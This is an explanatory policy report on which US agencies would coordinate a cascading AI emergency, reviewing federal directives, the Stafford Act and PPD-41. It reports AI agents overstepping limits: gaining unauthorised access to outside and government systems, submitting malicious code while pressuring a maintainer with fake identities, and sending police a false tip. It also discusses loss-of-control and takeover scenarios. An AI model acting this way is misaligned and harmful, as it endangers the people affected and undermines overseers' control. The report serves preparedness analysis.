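# Who leads when an AI emergency crosses government departments: cascading risks and agency responsibility in the United States

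## What a cascading AI emergency is and why its leadership is unclear

The United States government divides emergency work among departments mostly by the type of harm. The Department of Health and Human Services works with hospitals, and the Department of Energy works with electricity companies. Each is a sector risk management agency, the federal department responsible for working with one sector of critical infrastructure. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal computer networks and advises the companies that run critical infrastructure. The Department of Defense, which the current administration also calls the Department of War, is responsible for military systems.

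The division of responsibility among departments is poorly suited to general-purpose AI systems. The same model can write software, answer questions about biology and operate other programs, so one misused or faulty system could harm hospitals, power companies and military networks in the same week. Each department would have a good claim to lead on its own part of the emergency, but it isn't obvious which should lead the overall response.

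Events in the spring of 2026 were a mild preview of the problem. Anthropic, a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose AI models), announced Mythos, a model whose skill at cyber operations alarmed officials. Congress had created the Office of the National Cyber Director in 2021 to oversee the executive branch's response to new cyber problems, yet Lawfare, a publication on national security law, found it unclear whether that office was leading the response. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called in the heads of the largest banks. Horizon's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?*, a June 2026 guide from an organisation that places technical experts in federal offices, reports that Treasury had played very little part in AI policy six months earlier. According to the guide, the agencies leading in 2026 do so because the models' first large effects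 were on cybersecurity. A comparable shock in biology would probably put different agencies in the lead.

A cascading emergency is one in which a failure causes further failures in other sectors. For example, a power cut stops water pumps, and a hospital without water has to move its patients. Many serious AI accidents would not cascade. An AI tool that recommended wrong doses across a chain of hospitals could kill many people and still be a problem only for health officials.

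Failures can also begin in several sectors at once if the same AI system runs in those sectors or attacks them. Several agencies then start work on the same day, each on its own part of the problem and perhaps unaware that the parts are connected. When failures instead spread from one sector to another, the agency that sensibly took charge at first may be the wrong one to lead a few days later. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the fairly modest forecast that damaging incidents may become persistent as AI agents, meaning systems that take actions on their own, enter complex economic and technical systems.

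### Misuse, malfunction and loss of control

An AI system can be involved in such an emergency in three ways. In deliberate misuse, a person or a state uses the system to do harm, and the natural response is to pursue whoever is responsible. In a malfunction, the system causes harm that nobody intended, but its operators can still correct it or switch it off once they notice. In a loss of control, the system acts outside its operators' control and may not stop when told to.

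Some writers reserve the term "loss of control" for catastrophes. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, adopts the definition in the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which covers only cases where "regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible". Gruetzemacher separates adversarial loss of control, in which an AI system intentionally works against human control, from accidental loss of control, which can happen, for example, when many AI agents interact too fast for people to oversee them. Accidental loss of control is similar to malfunction, and a real incident could change from one into the other. For accidents, the paper recommends circuit-breakers, which are automatic cut-offs installed beforehand, like the halts that stop trading when a stock market falls. For an adversarial system that adapts, it recommends a planned series of increasingly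 severe steps, each needing deliberate authorisation.

Officials cannot choose between those remedies until they know what is happening, which may take days. To a water company, an intrusion by an AI agent may look much like one by a person, since both can involve a stolen password, malicious code and a pump that stops. Private parties, namely the owners of the affected networks and the developer of the model, hold most of the evidence that would distinguish the two.

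*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes how this uncertainty affected players in a crisis exercise that the research institute RAND ran four times in 2025. They played members of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the President in a crisis. They learned that a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, but nobody could tell them who had carried it out. A week later in the game, they were told that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and were spreading through computer systems worldwide.

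Before that news, the players' advice depended on whom they suspected. If China had attacked, the players saw an act of war and wanted to forestall Chinese moves elsewhere, for instance in the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists were responsible, the players wanted a broad coalition that included China. If the cause was a rogue AI agent, they wanted to cooperate rapidly with China to lock down networks. The United States could hardly treat China as an attacker and cooperate with it at the same time. Players found some steps worth taking whatever the cause, such as strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that might be compromised.

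RAND's designers wrote the week's delay into the script, so it is not an estimate of how long a real investigation would take. In one run, nine of the twelve players were junior analysts rather than seasoned officials. Still, the dependence on attribution seems credible because it appeared in every run, including those with former senior officials. Attribution matters for leadership because a suspected foreign attack makes the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies look like the natural leaders, a suspected crime points to the FBI, and a suspected software fault points to the developer and whichever agency regulates the affected sector. If the government chooses a leader based on the cause, it may have to choose before it knows the cause, or change leaders partway through the emergency.

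### What a leader can and cannot do

The lead agency is the agency named to coordinate the federal response, which means bringing other agencies to act on one plan while each keeps its own legal powers. Even when a lead agency is named promptly, the designation alone does not give it command over other agencies. Command is the legal power to give orders that another body must follow.

The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) can issue binding directives to civilian federal agencies about the security of their computer systems, but with hospitals and power companies it relies mainly on guidance, tools and persuasion. In a large cyber incident, federal agencies can form a unified coordination group, a temporary team of senior officials from several agencies that runs the federal response. Its members still act under their own agencies' laws, and federal emergency law determines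 much of what each may do.

The agency with the useful legal power may also be one that nobody expected to lead. In June 2026 President Trump issued an executive order on AI security and a companion memorandum on AI in national security. Neither gave a task to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that administers export controls. Within weeks, according to Horizon, Commerce used export controls to restrict foreign access to one frontier model, with the bureau's support.

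Consequence management means dealing with the effects of an emergency, such as outages and injuries, whatever caused them, while containment means stopping the AI system, or the use of it, that is causing the harm. Federal cyber planners make a similar distinction between asset response, which is helping victims protect and restore their systems, and threat response, which is investigating and disrupting whoever is responsible. The two distinctions match only loosely, because threat response is aimed at a culprit, and when an AI system malfunctions there is no culprit in the ordinary sense.

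Consequence management can begin before anyone knows the cause of an emergency. A hospital that loses power needs generators whether a storm, a hacker or an AI agent caused the outage. For containment, however, responders must know what to contain. Containment can also make the consequences worse, because people depend on many of the things an AI system needs to run. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity supply as the points at which a government could contain an AI system that had escaped control. The measures range from isolating a single system to shutting down power and accepting catastrophic damage to avoid something even worse.

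Few emergencies would be nearly that extreme, but smaller ones could create the same kind of conflict. An official trying to stop a rogue AI agent might want to disconnect a regional network that an official responsible for hospitals needs to move patients. Someone has to decide between them, and an agency that can only coordinate may be unable to do so.

### The case for settling duties in advance

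*AI Emergency Preparedness*, by Akash Wasil, Everett Smith, Corin Katzke and Justin Bullock (2024), examines whether the federal government could detect and respond to AI threats to national security. The question of who leads is one part of this wider study, which works through three scenarios.

The first is a loss of control. A company's earlier model made its AI research two to three times faster, and its new model makes that research ten times faster. Safety staff ask for a slowdown, but the company's leaders refuse because they fear that a less careful competitor will overtake them. More of the research passes to the system, which fewer and fewer employees understand. Eventually the system has enough resources and influence to attempt a takeover. For the first 48 hours, the paper recommends that the federal government halt the system's development, secure the model's weights (the learned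 numbers that make up the model) and assemble experts. It does not specify which agency would order the halt.

In the second scenario, a foreign state steals the weights of a similarly powerful model, probably with an insider's help, and runs it without adequate safeguards. In the third, a company publishes a model's weights after its tests suggest that the safeguards work. Within months someone finds a cheap way around them, and the model makes biological weapons easier to develop. For both scenarios, the paper mainly emphasizes prevention, because a government cannot recall weights once others have copies.

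The scenarios would involve different parts of the government. Theft by a foreign state is a matter for the intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense, while a biological attack would soon bring in health officials. The categories also overlap, since the stolen model in the second scenario may escape the control of the state that stole it, turning a misuse into a loss of control.

Wasil and colleagues divide preparedness into detection, escalation and response. Detection means that officials receive information about a threat. Wasil and colleagues found that the reporting rules of the time did not require developers to report a dangerous capability they noticed outside a formal safety test. Escalation means that officials recognise the information as threatening and pass it to senior people. A junior official might not know whom to tell, and a senior one might dismiss the warning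 because a model that is good at AI research does not sound dangerous. Response means that officials intervene effectively and in time.

Their ninth recommendation, of ten, is the "clearer delegation of agency responsibilities". They argue that AI could produce cascading risks that cut across departmental boundaries, and that officials might have only days or weeks to act, so each agency should know beforehand what its job is and what it is not. They suggest briefings, formal plans, practice exercises and written agreements between agencies, such as the one the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has with the Federal Emergency Management Agency for radiological emergencies. They class the recommendation under response but also offer it as a remedy for poor escalation. That second use may matter as much, because an official who does not know which agency is responsible does not know where to send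 a warning.

The paper also recommends triggers, which are conditions agreed in advance that start an emergency plan. It proposes an AI emergency preparedness office, which could clarify each department's duties. The paper does not say which department should have which duty.

The paper relies entirely on scenarios, which were chosen for plausibility and which it describes as illustrative. It calls its own detailed takeover story "quite unlikely" taken by itself. It does not measure how often agencies get in each other's way or test how officials behave. None of the scenarios follows a failure step by step from one sector to the next, so the cascade across departments is more a premise of the ninth recommendation than a result of the scenarios. The paper describes the leadership problem clearly but cannot show whether unclear duties would do much damage.

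It also describes a government that has since changed. The reporting rules it discusses came from President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which President Trump rescinded on January 20, 2025. The June 2026 order that now governs much of this work, Executive Order 14409, relies on voluntary cooperation from developers and focuses on cybersecurity. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists the tasks the order gives each agency, such as securing federal networks and building a clearinghouse for software flaws under Treasury's lead, but none of them is leading the response to an AI emergency.

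In October 2026 Trump created a task force called the "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence. It reports to the President and the White House chief of staff, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold's *White House's AI task force gets to work* (2026) reports that the group adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days to produce its answers, so they are due by mid-February 2027. CISA is not a member, and experts quoted in Geller's *As the White House touts its AI task force* (2026) said this could hamper its work with critical infrastructure operators.

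So the ninth recommendation still lacks an answer, but there are three options. The first is to use the existing emergency plans, on the grounds that agencies already know them and most of the work in any emergency is the same whatever the cause. The second is to lead from the White House, because only the President's own staff can settle disputes between departments of equal rank. The third is to name a permanent body, so that somebody has expertise, plans and contacts with frontier developers before the emergency begins.

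## How one AI failure could reach hospitals, power, networks and defence

The choice among those three options matters much less if AI failures rarely cross from one department's area of responsibility into another's. They could cross in four main ways. Many sectors may rely on the same AI model or cloud provider and fail together. One sector may need what another produces, as hospitals need electricity. Attackers may use one capable model against several kinds of target. AI agents may act on many outside systems before anyone notices. One emergency could easily involve more than one of these.

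### Shared models and cloud providers

Suppose a hospital chain, a bank and a power company buy software from three different suppliers, all of which build on the same AI model. The customers may not know they share a model. If the developer releases a faulty update, or the cloud provider whose data centres run the model has an outage, all three customers lose the same function at once. A similar failure happened without AI in July 2024, when a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers in hospitals, airlines and banks on one day. A flaw in a model could be harder to spot than a crash, because the software would keep running and make the same mistake everywhere.

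According to *The Invisible Backbone*, a report from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), only a handful of companies build the models that other sectors depend on, so a weakness in one model can pass into the software built on it. The report lists uses of AI in drug reviews, fraud detection, grid maintenance and military planning. ARI wants the President to designate AI as a critical infrastructure sector, but its examples mostly show that these sectors use AI. A bank can still open if it loses its fraud detection for a day, for example, so evidence of use doesn't establish whether a sector could manage without AI for a week.

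Reliance on the same suppliers seems to be growing. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for federal agencies, has negotiated a 27-month agreement to offer OpenAI's ChatGPT models across the government, which it expected to take effect on October 1, 2026. A shared model can quickly become unavailable. In June, US officials ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and on June 12 the company suspended both for every customer, according to NTD's *Anthropic Abruptly Disables 2 Claude Models*.

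### Physical dependence between sectors

Once an AI failure has cut the power, the disruption can spread to other services without any further AI fault. Suppose a faulty program blanks some screens in a grid operator's control room, and a power line then fails in the area the operator can no longer see. Homes and hospitals there lose electricity. Mobile phone masts switch to batteries, which run down after some hours. Repair crews then lose phone service, which slows repairs and prolongs the power cut. Meanwhile, hospital generators burn fuel, and fuel deliveries depend on pumps, traffic lights and payment systems that also need electricity.

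*How the U.S. Can Survive a Large-Scale AI Cyberattack*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS, opens with an imagined blackout in 2030 in which hospitals begin to run out of backup power. The scenario is not evidence that such a blackout is likely, but telecommunications, finance, healthcare and transport all rely heavily on electricity. Physical cascades tend to be slower than failures of shared software because batteries, generators and water tanks keep services running for a while, which gives officials time to act if they realise what is coming.

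### One model and several kinds of attack

Attacking a bank, a chemical plant and a government office once required people who understood each of them. A capable model can supply some of that knowledge and much of the labour. Jennifer Ewbank, a former CIA deputy director, describes an early case in HSToday's *Agentic AI Expands Critical Infrastructure Attack Surface Beyond Governance*. In 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group used Anthropic's coding agent against about 30 targets, including banks, government agencies, technology companies and chemical manufacturers, and the agent did most of the work. Anthropic detected the campaign, banned the accounts and told the authorities.

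The campaign shows that one model can help attackers in several sectors at once. But to cause a cascading emergency, the group would also have had to use its access to do damage in several places at about the same time, which is much harder than breaking in.

The same worry applies to biology. Anthropic designed Mythos 5 for biology research as well as cybersecurity. In October 2026 the British government's AI Security Institute published tests of whether general coding agents could rebuild specialised biological AI tools from limited information.

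### Agents that act before people notice

An AI agent may hold logins for hundreds of customers' systems. It can repeat a mistake on all of them within minutes, whereas a person who makes a mistake on one system will often notice before reaching the next. Ewbank adds that an agent doing harm can look just like one doing its job until the results appear.

A report by the contractor Booz Allen Hamilton found that attackers in 2025 took under 30 minutes on average to spread from their point of entry to other parts of a network, while defenders still needed days to detect them. Booz Allen sells products that promise faster detection, so the figures deserve some caution. The incidents of 2026 are better evidence, because the organisations that reported them had little to gain from admitting how late they noticed.

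### What happened in 2026

In July 2026 the UK institute was testing how well seven models could attack simulated networks. To see their full ability, it left internet access on and switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of the 122 runs acted against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that the Mythos 5 actions came from nine of that model's 43 runs. In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no real-world harm.

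If the maintainer had accepted the code, it could have reached anyone who installed the software. The actions began on July 25, but the institute discovered them only on July 28, when its general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test system. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. They could act that fast partly because the institute owned the machines, an advantage a federal official would not have when dealing with a private company's agent.

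*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test in simulation. Mythos 5 often attacked even in cases where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. Models from other developers gave similar results, so an organisation could not count on avoiding the problem by changing supplier.

Anthropic also found incidents in its own testing, and its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The test instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the models online. In one case, 15 systems downloaded malware that a model had uploaded, according to Open Magazine's *CLAUDE FOUND THE INTERNET*. The same outside partner built all four tests, so they are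 a small example of shared dependence. The earliest incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic found it only in August because its first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as severe.

On October 9 Anthropic disclosed milder behaviour in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude had run commands on a server it should not have touched, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the sites belonged to federal, state and local agencies. In one case Claude sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder, but a spam filter caught it before it reached detectives (Associated Press, *AI model submits false tip on Philadelphia Police unsolved homicide case*, 2026). Anthropic called the overall impact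 minimal, but outsiders cannot easily check that judgement because the company withheld the names of the organisations and some of the details. It briefed the White House and notified the agencies. The White House responded with a reporting mandate for AI companies (Curi, Caputo and Fried, *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, 2026).

OpenAI's disclosure of September 25 involved more federal bodies. Its agents had used two Securities and Exchange Commission websites and Census Bureau data in unexpected ways (Huamani and Burke, 2026, *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites*). The company found that the agents had read only public information and changed nothing at the Commission. Transluce, an independent research lab, found that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack an Education Department website, and the department found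 no damage. Transluce found further activity on websites of the Justice and Commerce Departments and five states, but could not clearly attribute all of it to OpenAI. Each agency could see only what happened on its own site, so it took OpenAI and Transluce to connect the events.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the hacking of Hugging Face, an AI company, was still the worst event. According to a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), OpenAI first admitted on July 21 that its models were responsible. The public already knew about the hack by then, but not that an AI system had carried it out.

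None of these incidents became a cascade. They are evidence for the early links of the chain, because agents reached outside systems, including those of several agencies, and discovery took anywhere from days to months. The evidence for the later links is much thinner. The most serious cases came from tests with the usual safeguards switched off, so they are a poor guide to how often agents would do the same in ordinary use. But UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reasonably argues that the behaviour also matters outside testing, because people increasingly give models long tasks without supervision.

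### An invented scenario

In this invented scenario, a developer sells an AI agent that maintains other companies' software. One customer makes building-management software, which controls cooling, batteries and backup generators. Forty hospitals, two grid operators and a military base use this product, and the agent has permission to change the software's settings at all 43 sites.

Hour 0 is 2 a.m. on a Tuesday in July. The agent classifies a group of settings as errors and replaces them everywhere. The new settings weaken the cooling, silence the cooling alarms and stop some generators from starting automatically. The developer's records show a successful maintenance job, and nobody sees a symptom or knows to look for one.

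By hour 6, operating theatres in eleven hospitals are too warm, and hospital engineers are ringing the software company. A server room at one grid operator has overheated and some control-room screens have gone blank, so staff are phoning neighbouring utilities for readings. On the base, a communications building has shut down and officers suspect an intrusion. The software company knows about the hospitals but not the base, which reports problems through military channels, and nobody knows that the three problems have a common cause.

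That afternoon a thunderstorm brings down a power line. The outage would normally be short, but the grid operator cannot see part of its network, and the power is still off at hour 24. Five hospitals have lost grid power, and the generators at two of them did not start, so ambulances are moving patients. Health officials see a hospital emergency, energy officials see a storm and a computer fault, and military officers see a possible foreign attack. The software company has just found the agent's changes in its logs. Nobody knows whether the agent malfunctioned or someone took it over, or whether it is still changing settings for other customers. Stopping the agent at once would prevent any further changes, but it would also remove the quickest way to restore the old settings.

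By hour 72 the developer has suspended the agent, and engineers are going from site to site restoring settings by hand. Power is back. The hospitals that took in patients are full and postponing operations. The base has disconnected from outside networks as a precaution, so its investigators have not compared their logs with anyone else's. Officials now accept that the failures share a cause. Nobody knows how many of the agent's other customers have the same problem, and investigators have not ruled out sabotage.

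The scenario depends on the storm arriving at the worst time and on the software company's bad practice of letting the agent change every site at once. If the company had tried the new settings at one hospital first, engineers would probably have found the fault on Tuesday morning in a single building. It seems more realistic that, by hour 6, hospital engineers, grid staff and military officers each hold a piece of the explanation and nobody has the job of putting the pieces together.

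### The arithmetic of coordination

By the third day, nine federal bodies have a reason to be involved. They are the Departments of Health and Human Services, Energy, Defense and Veterans Affairs (which runs some of the 40 hospitals), CISA, the FBI, the Federal Emergency Management Agency, the National Security Agency and the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission.

If n agencies must all keep one another informed directly, they need n(n − 1)/2 links, one for each pair. Nine agencies would need 36. If one of the nine acts as coordinator and the others report to it, they need only n − 1 links, or eight. Adding a tenth agency would require nine more links without a coordinator, but only one more with a coordinator.

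This is a decent argument for having a coordinator, but it overstates the benefit. Many of the 36 pairs have little to discuss, and a single conference call can replace most of the separate conversations. Passing news between agencies through a coordinator also takes time and can garble it, and if the coordinating office is overwhelmed or mistaken, all eight links are affected. The links themselves may fail, since CSIS expects an attack on several sectors to degrade digital communications.

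The formula also counts only federal bodies. Adding the 40 hospitals, the two grid operators, the software company and the developer brings the total to 53 organisations and 1,378 pairs, too many to manage directly. The formula gives every link equal weight, although a link to an agency that can order action is more useful than a link to one that can only pass on a request, and it doesn't show which agency should be at the centre.

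### Why most failures may stop early

A sceptic would say that the scenario assumes away the main protection, which is the differences between sectors. Hospitals and power companies mostly run different equipment, made by different suppliers and maintained by different people, so a fault that disables one will usually not affect the other. Even the electricity sector is divided, with more than 7,000 power plants spread over three separate grids in the continental United States. Essential services also keep ways of working without their computers. When hackers cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine in December 2015, engineers went to the substations and restored it by hand within hours.

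The incidents of 2026 fit this view quite well. In the UK case, a software maintainer rejected the malicious code, and a member of the public who was suspicious of it opened it only in a secure, isolated environment. A spam filter caught the false murder tip. None of these ordinary precautions required a national plan or a lead agency.

After its own incident, UK AISI wrote that the margin between failure and success was "narrow" in several cases, because it depended on human vigilance and not on a technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) similarly describes firewalls and malware detection as essential but possibly insufficient against an AI system that has escaped control. No incident so far has tested this judgement about future systems.

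Manual fallback has limits too. After criminals attacked the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021, hospitals went back to paper and kept treating patients, but they cancelled appointments for weeks. Fallback also depends on staff who still know the manual method, and there may be fewer of them as organisations hand routine work to AI. Amazon has extended a health agent to more than 200 million Prime members, according to HSToday, which can interpret laboratory results and support prescriptions without a clinician taking part in every routine exchange. A backup can also have the same fault as the system it replaces, as the generators do in the scenario.

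The sceptics are probably right about most incidents. Differences between sectors and ordinary caution have stopped every known case so far, and long chains of physical failure need several things to go wrong in turn. Their argument is weaker for failures that begin in several sectors at once, because a shared model or agent removes some of those differences. For the first six hours, officials may struggle to tell a failure that will spread from one that will not.

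## How the US government decides who coordinates an emergency

Once officials realise that a failure is spreading, they need to know who coordinates the federal response. The rules are in several statutes, a few presidential directives and one planning document. Congress and presidents wrote them for different emergencies, mainly natural disasters, terrorism and hacking. Most of the newer rules left the older ones in force, so two or three can apply to the same event at once.

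### The Secretary of Homeland Security's general role

Congress created the Department of Homeland Security in the Homeland Security Act of 2002, after the September 11 attacks. President George W. Bush then set out its secretary's role in the White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive/HSPD-5* (2003). Under HSPD-5 the secretary is the "principal Federal official for domestic incident management". The secretary must coordinate the federal resources used in terrorist attacks, major disasters and other emergencies if any one of four conditions applies:

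- another federal agency asks for the secretary's help;
- an emergency overwhelms state and local authorities, and they ask for federal help;
- more than one federal agency has become substantially involved in the response;
- the President directs the secretary to manage the incident.

A cascading AI emergency would almost certainly meet the third condition within a day or two. On a plain reading, the Secretary of Homeland Security is therefore already the US coordinator for such an emergency.

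The coordinating role gives the Secretary of Homeland Security very little power. Other agencies must cooperate with the secretary, but HSPD-5 does not change their legal powers. The Attorney General still leads criminal investigations of terrorism, and the Secretary of Defense keeps command of military forces, including those sent to help civilians. Robert Roller, a planning official at the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), points out in the trade journal Domestic Preparedness that the directive also gives the secretary no means of assigning work to other departments. Writing almost twenty years after Bush signed the directive, Roller found that since 2009 no secretary had taken overall responsibility for a major incident outside the department's core work.

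### The Stafford Act's two declarations

The Stafford Act, the main federal disaster law, comes closer than any other coordinating rule to giving the coordinator command over other agencies. The President activates it by declaring an "emergency" or a "major disaster", usually after a governor asks. FEMA, part of the Department of Homeland Security, then leads and coordinates the federal response. It can give other agencies specific disaster tasks, called mission assignments, which it pays for from its Disaster Relief Fund. For example, it might have the Army Corps of Engineers install generators at a hospital.

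The two declarations have very different definitions, both given in the Congressional Research Service's *FEMA's Role in Federal Management of Non-Stafford Act Incidents* (2026). An emergency is "any occasion or instance" in which the President decides that states need federal help to save lives, protect property and public health, or avert a catastrophe. The cause doesn't matter, so a purely digital event could qualify. A major disaster is either a natural catastrophe or, "regardless of cause, any fire, flood, or explosion". A software fault that shuts off a hospital's cooling could therefore qualify as a major disaster only if it led to a fire, flood, or explosion.

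In 1988, Congress deliberately narrowed the second definition, which had also covered any "other catastrophe". President Jimmy Carter had used the old law's similarly broad definition of an emergency for the chemical contamination at Love Canal in New York and for the arrival of Cuban refugees in Florida, and government auditors had asked Congress to make the law clearer.

A President could try to stretch the current wording. In 2020 President Trump approved major disaster declarations for COVID-19 in every state, the first for an infectious disease. But a virus is natural, and it would be much harder to describe a faulty AI agent that way. The broad definition of an emergency doesn't guarantee a declaration either, because the President alone decides whether to issue one. President George H. W. Bush refused Alaska an emergency declaration after the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill in 1989, and a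 local mayor told Congress he had done so because the disaster was man-made.

A major disaster declaration makes more kinds of aid available than an emergency declaration does, including money to rebuild public facilities. Aid under an emergency declaration is initially limited to $5 million, though the President can exceed that limit. FEMA coordinates under both, so the poor fit between digital events and the definition of a major disaster mostly affects funding. Who leads depends more on whether the President makes any declaration at all.

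### The National Response Framework and PPD-44

Most incidents that need a coordinated federal response never receive a Stafford declaration. For these, agencies rely on the National Response Framework, a general plan whose fourth and latest public edition dates from 2019. The framework is always in effect. It divides the work into 15 emergency support functions, each with a coordinating agency, and none of them is for AI. The Department of Health and Human Services coordinates public health and medical services, the Department of Energy coordinates energy, and FEMA coordinates information and planning. CISA coordinates a cross-sector function for businesses and infrastructure.

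Agencies can use these functions without a Stafford declaration, but FEMA then cannot use disaster money to pay for the work. Agencies have to reimburse one another, normally under the Economy Act, a 1932 law that lets one federal body buy services from another. This is routine in ordinary times, but in a fast emergency that involves nine federal bodies, it could easily lead to arguments about who pays.

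The support functions divide the work but don't determine who leads. Outside the Stafford Act, the President may designate a lead agency, or the agencies involved may agree on one. President Obama set out the lead agency's duties in Presidential Policy Directive 44 (PPD-44) in November 2016. According to the Congressional Research Service, the lead agency names a senior response official, who sets objectives and priorities, looks for gaps in the response, coordinates with states and companies, and speaks to the public. FEMA supports the lead agency when the agency or the President asks. It may scale back that support to protect its own legal duties, which could well happen in hurricane season. On June 1, 2025, only 12 percent of FEMA's incident workforce was available for new disasters.

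PPD-44 grew out of the view that the Secretary of Homeland Security is often the wrong default lead. Roller explains that officials had learned from a decade of emergencies to give the lead to the agency with the most legal authority over that type of incident. This principle is sensible for an oil spill or an epidemic, but it works badly for an AI emergency, because no agency has anything like general authority over AI systems, and authority over the effects would be split among several agencies.

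Obama also left HSPD-5 unchanged. HSPD-5 and PPD-44 are supposed to complement each other, but they rest on different assumptions about who should lead. Roller notes that even when the President picks the Department of Homeland Security, both directives apply and set different expectations for the lead agency and its supporters. The White House also at first gave PPD-44 to only a small group of agencies, although it was unclassified, so some of the officials who had to follow it couldn't read it.

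### Three leads for a significant cyber incident

Cyber incidents have their own directive, the White House's *Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016), known as PPD-41. It covers events on or through a computer network that endanger computers, the information in them, or physical infrastructure they control. An incident is "significant" if it is likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety.

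Neither definition requires an attacker, so an AI agent that mistakenly replaces the settings of a hospital's cooling system could cause a significant cyber incident under PPD-41. A model that gives doctors bad advice or helps someone design a pathogen probably could not, because every computer involved would be working normally.

For significant incidents, PPD-41 divides the federal response among three lead agencies:

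- The Department of Justice, acting mainly through the FBI, leads threat response, the pursuit of whoever is responsible.
- The Department of Homeland Security, now acting through CISA, leads asset response. Besides helping victims, it assesses whether the damage could cascade to other sectors.
- The Office of the Director of National Intelligence leads intelligence support, which means analysing the threat and identifying what the government doesn't yet know.

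HSPD-5 had taken the opposite approach in 2003, directing agencies to treat crisis management and consequence management as one function. The three-way split makes sense for a foreign hacking campaign, which needs detectives, engineers and analysts at once. Giving the FBI so large a role is less natural in a malfunction. The stated reason for that role is that significant incidents often involve at least the possibility that a foreign state is responsible. That possibility would be open early in an AI emergency, so the FBI would have grounds to take part even if the cause later proved to be a bad update.

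The three lead agencies meet in a unified coordination group with the sector risk management agencies for any affected sectors. States and companies may join too. A group forms when the National Security Council's senior committees order one, or when two or more of the agencies that regularly handle cyber policy request one. A group must also form if the incident affects companies on the Department of Homeland Security's list of those where a cyber incident could cause catastrophic regional or national harm.

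The group has no single head. PPD-41 describes it as a way to achieve unity of effort "and not to alter agency authorities", and each agency keeps operational control of its own people and equipment. CSIS calls the group an informal forum and argues that it leaves a gap in command, because CISA has no clear power to direct other agencies. If the incident also has physical effects, the White House's *Annex to the Directive on United States Cyber Incident Coordination* (2016) provides for a combined group that includes whichever agency is managing those effects. A cascading AI emergency would need this combined group, but the annex doesn't specify who leads it.

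Federal networks have separate rules. The Secretary of Defense manages both threat response and asset response on the military's network, and the Director of National Intelligence does the same on intelligence networks. When a significant incident affects several civilian agencies, each agency decides when to restart its own systems, and the White House budget office and the lead agencies can only give it a written recommendation.

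### Rating, planning for and declaring a cyber incident

The Obama administration issued a severity scale to go with PPD-41 so that agencies would describe incidents in the same terms. Incidents at level 3 or above count as significant.

| Level | Name | Expected effect on public health and safety, security, the economy and similar interests |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Unconfirmed or trivial event |
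| 1 | Low | Harm is unlikely |
| 2 | Medium | Harm is possible |
| 3 | High | Demonstrable harm is likely |
| 4 | Severe | Significant harm is likely |
| 5 | Emergency | Imminent threat to widespread infrastructure services, the stability of the government or people's lives |

The scale works well for AI emergencies because it measures harm rather than cause, so officials can rate an incident before they know whether a person or a program caused it. It works less well when the harm is spread across separate incidents, because officials can rate them together only if they know they are related. If operating theatres overheated in several hospitals and officials didn't know the incidents were related, each would probably rate only a 1 or a 2.

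The National Cyber Incident Response Plan describes how agencies, states and companies should put PPD-41 into practice. The Department of Homeland Security completed it in December 2016, nearly two years before Congress created CISA. CISA published a draft update for comment in December 2024. The draft relied on HSPD-5 and on Presidential Policy Directive 8, which deals with national preparedness. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Aims to Streamline Critical Infrastructure Resilience* noted that a new presidential review then covered both directives. CISA does not appear to have issued a final version since, so the last completed plan is ten years old and describes a department organised differently from today's.

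The Infrastructure Investment and Jobs Act of 2021 also allows the Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting the National Cyber Director, to declare a significant incident if one has occurred or is imminent and existing resources are probably insufficient. The director of CISA must then coordinate the asset response of every federal agency, and the secretary can spend from a dedicated fund to help the victims. A declaration lasts up to 120 days, and the secretary can renew it.

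This is a firmer basis for leadership than PPD-41, because a later President can't withdraw a statute. But the declaration doesn't affect threat response or cover incidents on military, intelligence and other national security systems, and Congress set the power to expire in 2028.

### The 16 critical infrastructure sectors

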